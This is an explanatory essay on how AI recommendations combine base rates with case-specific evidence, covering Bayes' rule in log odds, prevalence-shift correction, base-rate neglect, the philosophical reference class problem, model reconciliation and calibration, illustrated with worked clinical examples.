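# Separating base rates from case-specific evidence in AI recommendations

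## What a recommendation owes to the base rate and what to the case

An AI system that recommends a diagnosis, a loan decision or a prison sentence draws on two kinds of information. The base rate, also called the prior, is how common the outcome is in a stated population before anyone considers the facts of the case. Case-specific evidence is information about the particular patient, applicant or defendant that moves the estimate away from that rate. The user usually sees one number or label that combines the two. People who oversee such systems often want to know how much each contributed, but it is unclear whether anyone can tell them or whether they would use the answer well.

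### Bayes' rule in odds

Suppose 2% of patients at a clinic have a certain disease, and a patient over 65 comes in with an abnormal test. Suppose also that this combination of age and test result is 12 times as common among people with the disease as among people without it. The 12 is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

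The calculation is easiest in odds, the probability that something is so divided by the probability that it is not. A base rate of 2% means prior odds of 2:98. Bayes' rule, the theorem that governs how evidence changes a probability, then takes a simple form:

final odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds become 24:98, a probability of about 20%. Counting patients gives the same result. Of 10,000 patients at the clinic, 200 are ill and 9,800 are not. If 60% of the ill and 5% of the others show these findings, that is 120 ill patients and 490 healthy ones, so about 20% of the 610 patients with the findings are ill.

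At a referral clinic where 20% of patients have the disease, the same patient with the same findings would have prior odds of 20:80. The ratio of 12 turns those odds into 240:80, which is a probability of 75%.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The statistician I. J. Good, in *Weight of Evidence* (1985), called the logarithm of the likelihood ratio the weight of evidence and put the rule in words: "initial log-odds plus weight of evidence = final log-odds". Alan Turing, who used the idea in wartime codebreaking, named a unit for it, the ban, with logarithms to base 10. A tenth of that, the deciban, is by Good's account about the smallest difference in evidence that human judgment can perceive. The two clinics look like this in decibans:

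| | General clinic | Referral clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 2% | 20% |
| Prior log odds | −16.9 | −6.0 |
| Weight of evidence | +10.8 | +10.8 |
| Final log odds | −6.1 | +4.8 |
| Final probability | 20% | 75% |

On this scale the evidence has the same weight in both clinics, even though it adds 18 percentage points in one and 55 in the other. Good rejected differences in probability as a measure of support for this sort of reason, since going from three quarters to certainty takes far stronger evidence than going from one half to three quarters, although both are increases of a quarter. So it makes no sense to give the base rate's share of the 20% as a percentage. The base rate and the evidence each contribute a separate number, and here the two have opposite signs.

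In *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021) proposed explaining machine-learning outputs in this form, with the prior log odds shown separately from the weight of evidence. They observed that many explanation methods do not show the prior, and that those that do still explain the final probability, which combines prior and evidence.

Dividing the evidence further, among separate findings, is harder. Their weights simply add up only if the findings are independent of each other, both among the ill and among the healthy. Otherwise, the credit each finding gets can depend on which is counted first. Suppose that being over 65 has a likelihood ratio of 3, and that among people over 65 the abnormal test has a ratio of 4, for a combined ratio of 12. If the test has a ratio of 6 across all ages, then counting it first leaves age with a ratio of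 only 2, though the combined ratio is still 12.

Age is also hard to classify, because it is both a fact about the patient and membership of a group. One could leave it out of the evidence and start instead from the rate among the clinic's patients over 65. Their prior odds are 6:98, or about 6%, and the test's ratio of 4 brings them to the same 24:98. Treating age as evidence gives a base rate of 2% and strong evidence, while including it in the base rate gives 6% and weaker evidence, and both are correct. The same is true of sex, postcode and occupation. The split therefore depends on the reference class, the population whose frequency serves as the base rate, and philosophers have long argued about how to choose it.

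### Where a base rate sits in an AI system

A conventional prediction model learns the base rate from its training data. A model trained on records in which 2% of patients were ill will give probabilities that average about 2%, without anyone entering that figure. *ARMD-Predict* (Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that predicts from health records whether an infection will respond to a given antibiotic. The paper describes the frequency of resistance in the system's training data as "baked into" every calibrated output.

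Language models also absorb associations from text that nobody has compiled as statistics. For *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning by Large Language Models*, Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 case descriptions in which the patient's sex should not affect the initial diagnosis. They left the sex out and asked four models from 2024 and early 2025 to supply it in one word. At the middle of three randomness settings, all four models answered "female" for every psychiatry, rheumatology and haematology case and "male" for every cardiology and urology case. Forcing a choice exaggerates a lean, so the 100% does not measure the strength of the association. When allowed to abstain, the models mostly did. The associations may still matter for diagnosis. When the researchers stated the sex and asked for the five likeliest diagnoses, the male and female lists for the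 same case named different diseases in between 58% and 78% of comparisons. Some of that is probably sampling noise, since the lists overlapped less as the randomness setting rose.

Priors of this kind can be unstable. *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (2025) describes prompts that gave a language model a person's race, ethnicity or gender and no clinical facts. The model put women at lower risk of diabetes than men in one answer and at higher risk in another. A developer could not print such a prior beside the output, because it changes between answers.

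A hospital can also state the base rate in the prompt, for example that 2% of its patients have this disease. The model may use the number, ignore it, or combine it with a prior from training, and the final probability alone does not show which.

### Reasons for wanting the split

The most practical reason is moving a system from one population to another. Developers call a difference in base rates between the two prevalence shift, and *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), a paper on software for detecting early neoplasia in the oesophagus, lists three stages that it affects: recalibrating the model, setting the rule that turns scores into decisions, and assessing performance. If the developer discloses the base rate in the training data, the repair takes one line. Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues built it into their web application:

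local log odds = model's log odds − training log odds + local prior log odds

Subtracting the training term leaves the weight of evidence, and adding the local term gives the answer for the new hospital. Dividing the general clinic's odds of 24:98 by its base-rate odds of 2:98, then multiplying by the referral clinic's base-rate odds of 20:80, gives 3:1, which is the referral clinic's 75%.

To test the correction, the researchers trained models on three of their four hospital systems and applied them to the remaining one. In five of 20 comparisons, the resistance rate at the new site differed from the training rate by at least three percentage points. The correction reduced calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, in four of those five, and the mean over the five fell from 0.061 to 0.037. The test favoured the correction because it used the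 new site's actual resistance rate, which a hospital would have to estimate from past records.

An uncorrected shift in base rates can change the recommendation itself. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (Humpherys and Jones, 2026) gives the example of a hypothetical breast-imaging model that reports a 70% chance that a lesion is "probably benign" and a 30% chance that it is "low suspicion". If the developer built the model where those categories occur in a 90 to 10 ratio, and a diagnostic clinic uses it where the ratio is 60 to 40, the corrected figures for the same image are 28% and 72%, which makes "low suspicion" the more likely category.

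All of this assumes that the likelihood ratio stays the same from one population to another, which it often does not. *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* gives two reasons. Most tests impose a cut-off on a continuous measurement, and populations differ in features such as the severity of the disease, so the share of ill people who test positive depends on which ill people are tested. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* cites an exercise test for coronary artery disease whose likelihood ratio was 3.8 in people with high systolic blood pressure and 17.0 in people with lower pressure. With a base rate of 20%, a positive result raises the probability of disease to 49% in the first group and 81% in the second. A disclosed weight of evidence, like a base rate, is therefore specific to a population. The referral clinic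 in the worked example might well have a ratio below 12, because its patients without the disease presumably came with some other complaint, which may also produce abnormal tests.

Another reason is to keep people from counting the base rate twice. Doctors combine a test result with their own estimate of how likely the disease was beforehand, but they let a consultant's considered opinion replace that estimate. Humpherys and Jones point out that an AI output can be either, and that the display seldom makes clear which. Suppose a doctor at the general clinic sees "20%", takes it for a test result, and lowers it because the disease is rare there, although the figure already accounts for that. Multiplying the odds of 24:98 by the prior odds of 2:98 again gives about 0.5%, and the doctor sends home a patient with a one-in-five chance of being ill. Humpherys and Jones ask developers to specify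 whether an output is a likelihood or a final probability and, if it is a final probability, which prevalence it assumes. Finding out how often users actually double count would require experiments on people.

The split could also show that the system never examined the case. In *Hearsay* (2026), models that take images and text gave diagnoses even when no image was attached, and the diagnoses changed with the stated age and sex. A user who saw that the scan had contributed nothing would know not to rely on the diagnosis. But a total weight of zero does not prove that the system ignored the evidence, because two strong findings can cancel each other out. The user would need to see the weight of each finding, which raises the difficulties over order described above.

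Finally, people may be entitled to individual consideration, and sometimes the law requires it. A US federal rule in the eCFR's *Benefits and Beneficiary Protections* requires private insurers that run Medicare plans to decide whether care is medically necessary based on the patient's medical history, physician recommendations and clinical notes, among other things. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, applied the rule to algorithms in its *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements* (2024). An algorithm does not comply if it decides coverage from "a larger data set instead of the individual patient's medical history".

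It is doubtful how far a split between base rate and case evidence could prove compliance with the Medicare rule, because the likelihood ratio of 12 was itself estimated from other patients. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2017) reports Schauer's argument that decisions which appear to consider the individual are generalisations in disguise. On that view, the weight of evidence is no more individual than the base rate, only drawn from a narrower group. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) accepts that adding facts to a rule makes it more individualised, but asks whether even a rule that used every relevant fact would be enough. The Medicare rule sets a more modest standard. If the patient's record contributed nothing to a denial, the insurer would have trouble showing that it complied, and a trustworthy split would reveal this, but a large contribution would not by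 itself show that the denial was lawful.

### How people handle base rates

Base-rate neglect is the tendency to give the base rate too little weight, or none, when judging how probable something is. Someone who ignores the base rate entirely, on hearing that the findings are 12 times as common among the ill, concludes that the odds are 12 to 1, or 92%, at either clinic. Psychologists have studied the tendency since at least the 1970s, mostly with problems in which the base rate is very low and the test very accurate. *On the generality and cognitive basis of base-rate neglect* (Stengard, Juslin and colleagues, 2022) covers a wider range of problems. Neglect still appeared on average, but people fell into two groups, those who ignored the base rate almost entirely and those who took almost full account of it.

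*Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning* (Howe, Perfors and colleagues, 2022) found a similar spread by another method. Participants drew a histogram of what they expected a bag of red and blue chips to contain, saw five chips, and drew a new histogram. About 51% practically disregarded their first histogram when drawing the second, and 18% gave it close to its proper weight. In a later experiment, some participants received a prior and others formed their own. Among those who received one, 26% ignored it and 41% weighted it properly, while among those who formed their own, 44% ignored it and 23% weighted it properly. That is encouraging for disclosure, but in another experiment, with a more sharply peaked prior, only 3% of the people who received that prior used it fully. About half of the participants in the first experiment also gave the chips too little weight,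 so people can underweight the evidence as well as the base rate.

One display is unlikely to suit everyone, partly because people may use different methods to get from a stated base rate and a test's accuracy to a probability. In *Heterogeneity of Rules in Bayesian Reasoning*, Woike, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (2023) examined whether a single process explains people's answers, and their evidence favoured several different rules. Training does not remove the difficulty either. When Alvarez-Melis and colleagues gave their explanation tool to ten machine-learning practitioners, most could use it, but some struggled with the idea of a prior probability.

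### Three possible disclosures

A disclosure is a statement to the user of what in an output comes from the base rate and what comes from the case. It could describe three different things.

The true statistical split is a fact about patients, so it is the same whatever software the clinic runs. At the general clinic, it is a base rate of 2% and a likelihood ratio of 12, once someone has chosen which population to use and which facts belong to the case.

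The split the model computed is a fact about the software, and it cannot be inferred from the output. Prior odds of 8:98 and a likelihood ratio of 3 also give 24:98. A model with those settings overestimates how common the disease is and underrates the findings, but the two errors cancel for this patient. They probably would not cancel for a patient with a normal test. A model may also not compute a separate prior and likelihood ratio at all. The antibiotic models are large collections of decision trees, and the web application calculates the likelihood ratio in the correction formula afterwards, by subtraction. That ratio matches the statistical split only to the extent that the models' probabilities are accurate.

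A language model's account of how it separated the base rate from the case evidence may not describe how it reached its answer. It can write that it started from 2% and multiplied by 12, with correct arithmetic, when a learned association between old age and the disease actually produced the answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if the reasons it gives match what influenced the output. The contradictory answers about diabetes give reason to doubt the model's explanations, since at most one of those answers can describe a fixed prior.

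Researchers can use patient outcomes to test the statistical split between the base rate and the case evidence, but outcomes reveal little about what the model computed. To find that out, researchers have to change the inputs or measure the model's internal workings. They can judge the model's own account only by comparing it with those results.

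## Arguments from philosophy about which group supplies the base rate

The 2% in the worked example is the rate of disease among all the clinic's patients. The patient also belongs to groups in which the disease is more common, such as people over 65 and people with an abnormal test. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among such groups the reference class problem, and anyone who writes a disclosure has to make that choice.

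### Venn's question and Reichenbach's answer

The English logician John Venn described the problem in the nineteenth century, using an imaginary man called John Smith who is 30, lives in India and has cancer. Venn supposed that 98 in 100 men of 30 live another year, along with 90 in 100 residents of India and 20 in 100 people with cancer. All three proportions can be correct because each describes a group, whereas universal laws that gave incompatible answers about Smith could not all be true. Venn held that logic gives no reason to prefer one group to another, so the choice has to rest on practical considerations. A narrower group resembles Smith more closely, but a very narrow one has too few members to give a stable figure.

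The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed a rule for choosing the group. In a passage that *On the Reference Class Problem* (2014) reproduces, he considered a man of forty with tuberculosis and asked whether to use the death rate among men of forty or among people with tuberculosis. He thought it obvious that one should use "the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics".

### Why narrowing the class does not settle the choice

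Reichenbach's rule works when the classes are nested, as patients over 65 are within all patients, but often the classes only overlap. In *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference*, Chang, Diana and Tolbert (2024) define the problem as one where a person belongs to two classes, neither of which contains the other, and the outcome has a different frequency in each.

The clinic has such a pair of classes. Suppose that 2,600 of its 10,000 patients are over 65, and 150 of those (6%) are ill. Another 1,375 patients, some of them the same people, have an abnormal test, and 150 of those (11%) are ill. Neither class is narrower in the sense Reichenbach's rule needs. The natural choice is the rate among the 610 patients in both classes, of whom 120 (20%) are ill, but using it requires someone to have counted them. From the separate totals alone, the rate in the overlap could be anything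 from about 8% to 100%, and treating age and test result as independent would overestimate it at 27%.

The usual view, following Reichenbach, is that one may infer nothing about a case when statistics are missing for the overlap between the groups it belongs to. But Thorn argues in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem* that an informative conclusion is often possible. Even if Thorn is right, such a conclusion is an estimate for a group that nobody has observed, so a disclosure that presented it as a measured base rate would be misleading.

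The data also run out as the class narrows. Thirteen yes-or-no facts, each dividing the remaining patients in half, would reduce 10,000 patients to about one, and the figures become unreliable well before that. With 120 ill out of 610, a 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from roughly 17% to 23%. With 5 ill out of 25, also about 20%, it runs from about 7% to 41%. Reichenbach's requirement that the statistics be "reliable" is meant to limit the narrowing, but it sets no threshold, so two careful statisticians could stop at different classes. The narrowest class contains only the patient, and its rate is either 0% or 100% depending on whether the patient is ill, which is what the doctor is trying to find out.

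Courts have faced this problem. US authorities arrested Charles Shonubi, a Nigerian citizen who worked as a toll collector in New Jersey, at JFK airport with 103 balloons of heroin in his digestive tract. His sentence depended on how much he had smuggled over all his trips, possibly eight. As Chang and colleagues recount, a government statistician estimated the total from records of Nigerian smugglers caught at JFK between the first and last of those trips. The statistician could have used smugglers caught anywhere, smugglers living in New Jersey, or toll booth operators, and each class would have given a different estimate. Few people would defend using toll booth operators, but they would reject that class because of a belief about what causes smuggling, and that belief doesn't come from the frequencies.

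### Hájek's argument that every interpretation has the problem

An event can be classified in various ways, and its probability can change with the classification. Philosophers usually treat this as an objection to frequentism, the view that a probability is a relative frequency. In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), Hájek argued that interpreting the 20% as something other than a frequency would not remove the problem, because versions of the main alternatives to frequentism face it too. Those alternatives define probability as a share of equally possible cases, the support that evidence gives a hypothesis, a physical tendency, or a degree of belief.

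Treating an AI system's outputs as degrees of belief, the last of these options and the most tempting for users, does not free a developer from choosing a reference class. A user could read 20% as how confident to be, but a doctor who wants that confidence to answer to the facts still has to decide whether the 2%, the 6% or the 11% should constrain it. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) makes this point in a reply to Fuller. It argues that the real question is which objective considerations ought to constrain a person's degrees of belief, and that the difficulty with individual cases does not come from choosing the wrong interpretation of probability.

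### The same 20% under five classes

The patient over 65 with an abnormal test has final odds of 24:98 however we describe the calculation. The table shows what a disclosure could report about her. One row uses a class from outside the clinic, assuming that 8% of patients over 65 at all the region's clinics have the disease.

| Class that supplies the base rate | Base rate | Facts left as evidence | Evidence multiplies the odds by | Final probability |
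|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients at the clinic | 2% | Age, abnormal test | 12 | 20% |
| Clinic patients over 65 | 6% | Abnormal test | 4 | 20% |
| Patients over 65 across the region | 8% | Abnormal test, attendance at this clinic | 2.8 | 20% |
| Clinic patients with an abnormal test | 11% | Age | 2 | 20% |
| Clinic patients over 65 with an abnormal test | 20% | None | 1 | 20% |

Every row is correct. In the regional row, attending this clinic counts as evidence about the patient. The disease is rarer among the clinic's older patients than among the region's, so attendance is slight evidence against it, with a ratio of about 0.7. This lowers the ratio for the remaining evidence from 4 to 2.8.

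The bottom row follows Reichenbach's rule as far as the data allow and leaves no case-specific evidence. Each fact added to the definition of the class raises or lowers the base rate and stops counting as case-specific evidence, so the rule meant to give the best estimate of the patient's risk also gives the least informative split. Because the split is defined only once someone has chosen a class, a reader of the bottom row could conclude that the system ignored the patient, while a reader of the top row could conclude that it relied heavily on her findings, even though the system and the patient are the same.

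### Reconciling two models that disagree

The choice of reference class can change the final risk estimate, even before anyone separates that estimate into a base rate and case-specific evidence. Chang and colleagues describe a study of three validated scores for the risk of coronary heart disease. The scores' developers used similar risk factors but different datasets. Guidelines recommend aspirin for people at high risk but not for those at low risk. In a nationally representative population, the recommendation for at least 60% of the patients who might receive aspirin depended on which score the doctor used.

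Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, proved that two models need not stay in such a disagreement. Their procedure uses the disagreement itself to find a class on which to test the models:

1. Find the people for whom the two probabilities differ by more than a chosen tolerance. Put those for whom the first model's figure is higher in one group and those for whom the second's is higher in another.
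2. Measure how often the outcome occurred in each group, using data that neither model was trained on. The models' average predictions for a group differ by more than the tolerance, so at least one of them must be wrong by at least half of it.
3. Choose the model and group with the largest error, giving more weight to larger groups. Add one fixed correction to all of that model's predictions in the group, so that their average matches the measured rate.
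4. Repeat until the models disagree about less than a chosen share of people.

Each correction lowers the model's Brier score, which is the average squared gap between its probabilities and the outcomes, counted as 1 or 0. The reduction equals the group's share of the population times the square of the correction. The score cannot fall below zero, so the process must end. The number of data points it needs does not grow with the complexity of the models.

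The clinic's two overlapping classes provide a small test of the procedure. Suppose one model uses only age and another uses only the test result, and each gives the correct rate for its own classes. The models' figures differ by more than four percentage points for a third of the patients. The procedure first raises the age model's figures by 8 points for everyone with an abnormal test, then lowers them by about 4 points for older patients with a normal test. After that, the two models' figures are within four points of each other for every patient.

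| Patients | Number | Actual rate | Age model at first | Age model after | Test model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 65, abnormal test | 610 | 19.7% | 5.8% | 13.7% | 10.9% |
| Over 65, normal test | 1,990 | 1.5% | 5.8% | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| Younger, abnormal test | 765 | 3.9% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 10.9% |
| Younger, normal test | 6,635 | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.6% |

The age model is now more accurate overall. But for the patient in the worked example, the two models ended at 14% and 11%, while the rate among patients like her is 20%. The estimate for younger patients with an abnormal test became less accurate because the procedure gave them the same correction as the older patients in their group. Roth and colleagues state explicitly that they guarantee agreement between the models but not their accuracy, and that the process can stop well before the models are right.

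More data would not always close the gap, because some differences cannot be detected from outcomes. Roth and colleagues describe two worlds that nobody could tell apart using rainfall records. In one, every day has a 50% chance of rain. In the other, God chose half of the days at random, before time began, to be certain of rain and the rest to be certain of none.

In the clinic, though, a doctor who thought to check the 610 patients would find the error. Roth and colleagues propose a way to correct such errors, which they call a contestable model and which comes with its own reserved data. Anyone can challenge the model by naming a group, and the model changes if the group is large enough and the model's average for it is far enough off. This lets people argue over the choice of class and propose their own, which seems healthier than leaving it to the developer, although somebody still has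 to propose the right class.

The guarantee also leaves out a few individuals. Roth and colleagues imagine a man called Kasey who is among the 1% on whom two reconciled models still differ. They don't say what Kasey's true probability is, but they suggest that, because such cases are rare, an institution could send them to a panel of experts or use whichever prediction is more favourable to the person. All of this assumes that both sides accept the same data as representative of the population. That assumption fails when a hospital and a vendor disagree about whether the vendor's training data resemble the hospital's patients.

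Chang and colleagues hold that the reference class problem is equivalent to the problem of equally good models that make different predictions, and that reconciliation therefore solves both. Roth and colleagues are more cautious and deny that they have resolved either. Their caution is justified for a disclosure that separates the base rate from the case-specific evidence. Reconciliation changes the final probability but not how it is divided, so two models that agree on 20% are equally compatible with all five rows of the earlier table.

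Once someone has named a class, reconciled models must imply roughly similar base rates for it. Even if they differ by more than one percentage point on at most 1% of patients, the theorem allows their average predictions for the clinic's over-65s to be almost five points apart, when the actual rate is 6%. Tolerances in percentage points are also loose for rare diseases. One model could give a patient a 1% chance of disease and the other 2%, and they would count as agreeing, although the second figure means about twice the odds.

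### Probabilities as the outputs of prediction methods

Höltgen (2026) gives a more radical response in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, arguing that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem". On Höltgen's account, every probability comes from a prediction method with two parts. Somebody first makes an abstraction of the situation, for example by recording a patient's age and test result and ignoring everything else. A predictor, which can be anything from a look-up table to a neural network, then turns the abstraction into a number. On this view, the patient has no true probability for a reference class to reveal. A method is useful if its predictions are calibrated on the sets of cases that matter to the user, meaning that the probabilities in each set add up to the number of events that occur in it. Different methods may be calibrated on different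 sets, so the user chooses one that suits the purpose.

Calibration over the whole clinic cannot determine which method to use for the patient in the example. Four methods correctly predict 200 cases among the 10,000 patients: giving everyone 2%, the age model, the test model before any reconciliation, and a method that uses both age and test result. For this patient, they give 2%, 6%, 11% and 20%, respectively. Only the last is also calibrated for the 610 older patients with an abnormal test. Requiring calibration for that group means singling it out, which is much the same decision as choosing it as a reference class.

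Höltgen gives a reason for choosing one set over another, which Venn and Reichenbach lacked. The sets that matter are those whose members have the same stakes, because calibration on them lets a decision-maker predict the total benefit or harm of a policy. This is more useful to a hospital that refers thousands of patients for the same scan than to a patient, who makes the decision once. Höltgen discusses Angelina Jolie, whose doctors told her that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, presumably based on data from women with a particular genetic mutation. Höltgen accepts the 87% as Jolie's own risk, as long as one remembers that it depends on the model, but concedes that calibration is too much to hope for over a handful of grave decisions. In such cases, a method's good record elsewhere still gives some reason to trust the number, though a weaker one. The hospital and the patient may therefore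 have good reasons to want different methods, and the theory provides no way to decide whose interests should prevail.

The reply is more useful as an account of what it means to separate a base rate from case-specific evidence. If every probability comes from a method, a base rate is the prediction from a coarse abstraction ("a patient at this clinic"), and the final probability is the prediction from a finer one ("a patient at this clinic, over 65, with an abnormal test"). The weight of evidence is the difference between the two in log odds. A disclosure therefore compares two predictions, and its author has to say what the coarse one was. Users of attribution methods, which score each input's contribution, make the same decision when they pick a baseline.

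### Is it enough to name the class?

Naming the class comes close to Hájek's response, which was to treat conditional probabilities as basic. A frequentist could then decline to give an unqualified probability that Venn's John Smith will survive, but give one for a consumptive Englishman aged 50. Höltgen objects that even this does not fix a number, because different mortality tables give different rates for the same description. The objection is fair, and a developer can meet most of it by adding the source of the data and the count. If a report says "Of 2,600 patients over 65 at this clinic, 150 had the disease" instead of "Base rate: 6%", an auditor can check the claim and see how much data the rate is based on.

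Someone with an interest in the outcome could name the class honestly and still choose whichever row of the table looks best. An insurer that wanted to show it had considered a patient individually would report the 2% base rate and the factor of 12, while a critic of the same decision would report the 20% base rate and the factor of 1. The obvious safeguard is for a hospital or regulator to fix the class before any cases arrive and use it for every patient, so that the evidence reported for different patients is at least comparable.

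Which reference class to use depends on what the disclosure is for. An engineer correcting a model for a new hospital needs the base rate in the model's training population specifically. A doctor who might count the base rate twice needs the class they would otherwise have started from, probably the clinic's own patients. A reviewer checking whether a patient's record affected a decision needs a class broad enough that the whole record counts as case-specific evidence. A developer could print two or three rows of the table, but that might confuse people who already find one prior difficult.

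There may be no reference class to name for a language model, because its learned tendency to favor one diagnosis for women need not match how often that diagnosis occurs in any real group of patients. If a hospital states its own rate in the prompt, the disclosure can name the patients that rate came from, but this describes the answer accurately only if the model used the rate.

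## What calibration can and cannot certify

A forecaster is calibrated if its stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies. Let Y be 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it does not, and let s be the forecast. Calibration requires that

P(Y = 1 | s = r) = r

for every value r that the forecaster uses, so that 20% of the people who receive a forecast of 20% have the outcome. An auditor can check this from a list of forecasts and outcomes, with no access to the system itself. But the formula contains no term for the facts of the case, and a forecaster can satisfy it without reading any of them.

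### Two calibrated forecasters

In a hypothetical population of 1,000 people, 100 (10%) will develop a disease. Forecaster A gives everyone 10%. Forecaster B gives 40% to 200 people and 2.5% to the other 800. Of the 200, 80 fall ill, and of the 800, 20 do, so both of B's figures are right. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, although all A knows about each person is that they belong to this population.

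The Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, does distinguish A from B. A lower score is better. A's error is 0.9 for the 100 people who fall ill and 0.1 for the 900 who do not, so its score is (100 × 0.81 + 900 × 0.01) / 1,000 = 0.09. The same calculation for B gives 0.0675.

Allan Murphy showed in 1973 where such differences come from. Put everyone who received the same forecast into one group. Group k contains a share wₖ of the people, its forecast is pₖ, and the outcome occurs in it with frequency oₖ. Within the group, a share oₖ of people have a squared error of (1 − pₖ)² and the rest have pₖ². The average is

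oₖ(1 − pₖ)² + (1 − oₖ)pₖ² = (pₖ − oₖ)² + oₖ(1 − oₖ)

Now average over the groups. The group frequencies average to the overall base rate, o, so the last term becomes o(1 − o) minus the spread of the group frequencies around o:

Brier score = Σwₖ(pₖ − oₖ)² − Σwₖ(oₖ − o)² + o(1 − o)

The first sum is the calibration error, which Murphy called reliability. The second sum is resolution, which measures how far the outcome frequencies in the groups differ from the base rate. The remaining term depends only on the base rate. *Foresight Arena* (2026), which uses the decomposition to compare AI forecasting agents, describes this term as the irreducible uncertainty of the outcomes.

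B's resolution is 0.2 × (0.4 − 0.1)² + 0.8 × (0.025 − 0.1)² = 0.0225, which equals the gap between the two scores. The table adds Forecaster C, who divides people into the same groups as B but overstates everyone's risk.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% for all | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| B | 40% for 200, 2.5% for 800 | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.0675 |
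| C | 70% for 200, 20% for 800 | 0.0425 | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

C has a worse Brier score than A, even though it has as much information about these people as B does. A poor Brier score therefore doesn't show whether a system used case-specific evidence, and neither does good calibration.

*Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on triage, the decision about how urgently a patient needs care. Each model gave probabilities for four possible actions at 135 points in patients' cases. The study also scored a baseline, a real example of Forecaster A, that gave every case the same four probabilities, copied from the frequencies in other cases. The baseline's calibration error, the average gap between confidence in the most likely action and how often that action was correct, was 0.009. The models' errors ranged from 0.133 to 0.317.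 A hospital that chose by calibration alone would pick the baseline, which recommends non-urgent care for everyone, even though four of the five models had better Brier scores.

Raw Brier scores also mislead when the outcome is rare. *ITU-DESC* (2026) reports a score of 0.021 for a model that predicts dementia in UK Biobank, a large British health study. Giving everyone the average risk would have scored 0.022. The dementia model removes about 7% of the error of such a constant forecast, while B removes 25% despite its much worse score of 0.0675.

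### What resolution leaves open

Positive resolution shows that the forecaster has some information that distinguishes people, but not which information it has. Suppose the 200 people to whom B gives 40% are everyone over 70. B then needs only the date of birth from each record. The 40% is the base rate for people over 70, and whether age counts as case-specific evidence depends on which reference class we choose.

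Resolution is also an average over people. A Forecaster D might examine 250 of the 1,000 people well enough to give 100% to the 25 who will fall ill and 0% to the other 225, then give the remaining 750 the base rate of 10% without examining them. D is calibrated and has a resolution of 0.0225 and a Brier score of 0.0675, the same as B. Three quarters of D's patients received only the base rate, and they can't tell this from the overall score.

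Resolution also does not reflect facts that change a forecast without improving it. Suppose a forecaster gave a 15% chance of disease to people with surnames in the first half of the alphabet and 5% to everyone else. If surnames had nothing to do with the disease, resolution would be zero, even though each forecast depended on a fact about the person. The use of surnames would appear only as a small calibration error.

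### Calibration within many groups at once

Computer scientists have a stricter test, multicalibration, that closes part of this gap. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) defines it using a list of possibly overlapping reference classes. In every class on the list, the model's average forecast must match the observed frequency to within a chosen tolerance. The list can include classes defined by the model's own output, such as everyone given a 20% forecast, so the test can cover ordinary calibration too.

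Forecaster B fails this test once somebody lists the right class. Suppose that 100 of the 200 people over 70 have an abnormal scan and that 70 of them fall ill, compared with 10 of the 100 with a normal scan. B's forecast of 40% for all 200 is correct on average, but it is 30 percentage points too low for people with an abnormal scan and 30 points too high for the rest. Changing the forecasts to 70% for an abnormal scan and 10% for a normal one lowers B's overall Brier score from 0.0675 to 0.0495.

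The algorithm essentially repeats such repairs until the model passes on every listed class. Like reconciliation, it must end. The amount of data it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of classes, so a developer can list a great many, although rare classes and tight tolerances require a lot of data.

Unlike ordinary calibration, multicalibration can show that a model uses case-specific evidence. Suppose the groups checked include people with an abnormal scan and people without one, and illness is much more common in the first group. A model that passes must give that group higher forecasts on average, so it must be using the scan or a proxy for it.

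The test still concerns averages. A table with one row for each combination of age group and scan result would pass on all of those classes, even though it gives everyone in a row the same forecast. Höltgen objects to methods that guarantee calibration this way because they are not much better than predicting the average in each group, and whoever defines the groups decides in advance who gets an individual forecast. Roth and colleagues point out that models can pass on the same long list of classes and still disagree about many individuals. Only calibration on every possible class, including those with a single member, would determine each person's forecast, and nobody has enough data for that.

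### Does a calibrated score mean the same thing for everyone?

Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, argues that calibration within groups such as races does not guarantee that scores "mean the same thing" for members of each group, because each person belongs to many groups. Writers on algorithmic fairness often defend this kind of calibration by saying that it does, which would let a judge read a risk score of 8 out of 10 as 80% without asking about the defendant's race.

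In Hu's example, an algorithm gives a score of 8 to people in eight equally large groups, defined by race, age and sex. One of these people is Emily, a 20-year-old white woman. The table shows how often the outcome occurs among people with a score of 8 in various groups that include her. The figure for white women follows from Hu's numbers.

| People with a score of 8 | Outcome occurs in |
|---|---|
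| White people | 80% |
| 20-year-olds | 80% |
| White 20-year-olds | 80% |
| Women | 67.5% |
| White women | 65% |
| White women aged 20 | 70% |

The algorithm is calibrated by race, by age and by the two together, but not by sex, since the rate among men with a score of 8 is 92.5% rather than 80%. Reading Emily's 8 as 80% means using the rate for white people or 20-year-olds instead of the rate for women, and calibration by race and age does not justify that choice. Calibrating the algorithm by sex too would help her, but only perfect predictors are calibrated in every group, because one can always group together the people an imperfect predictor is wrong about.

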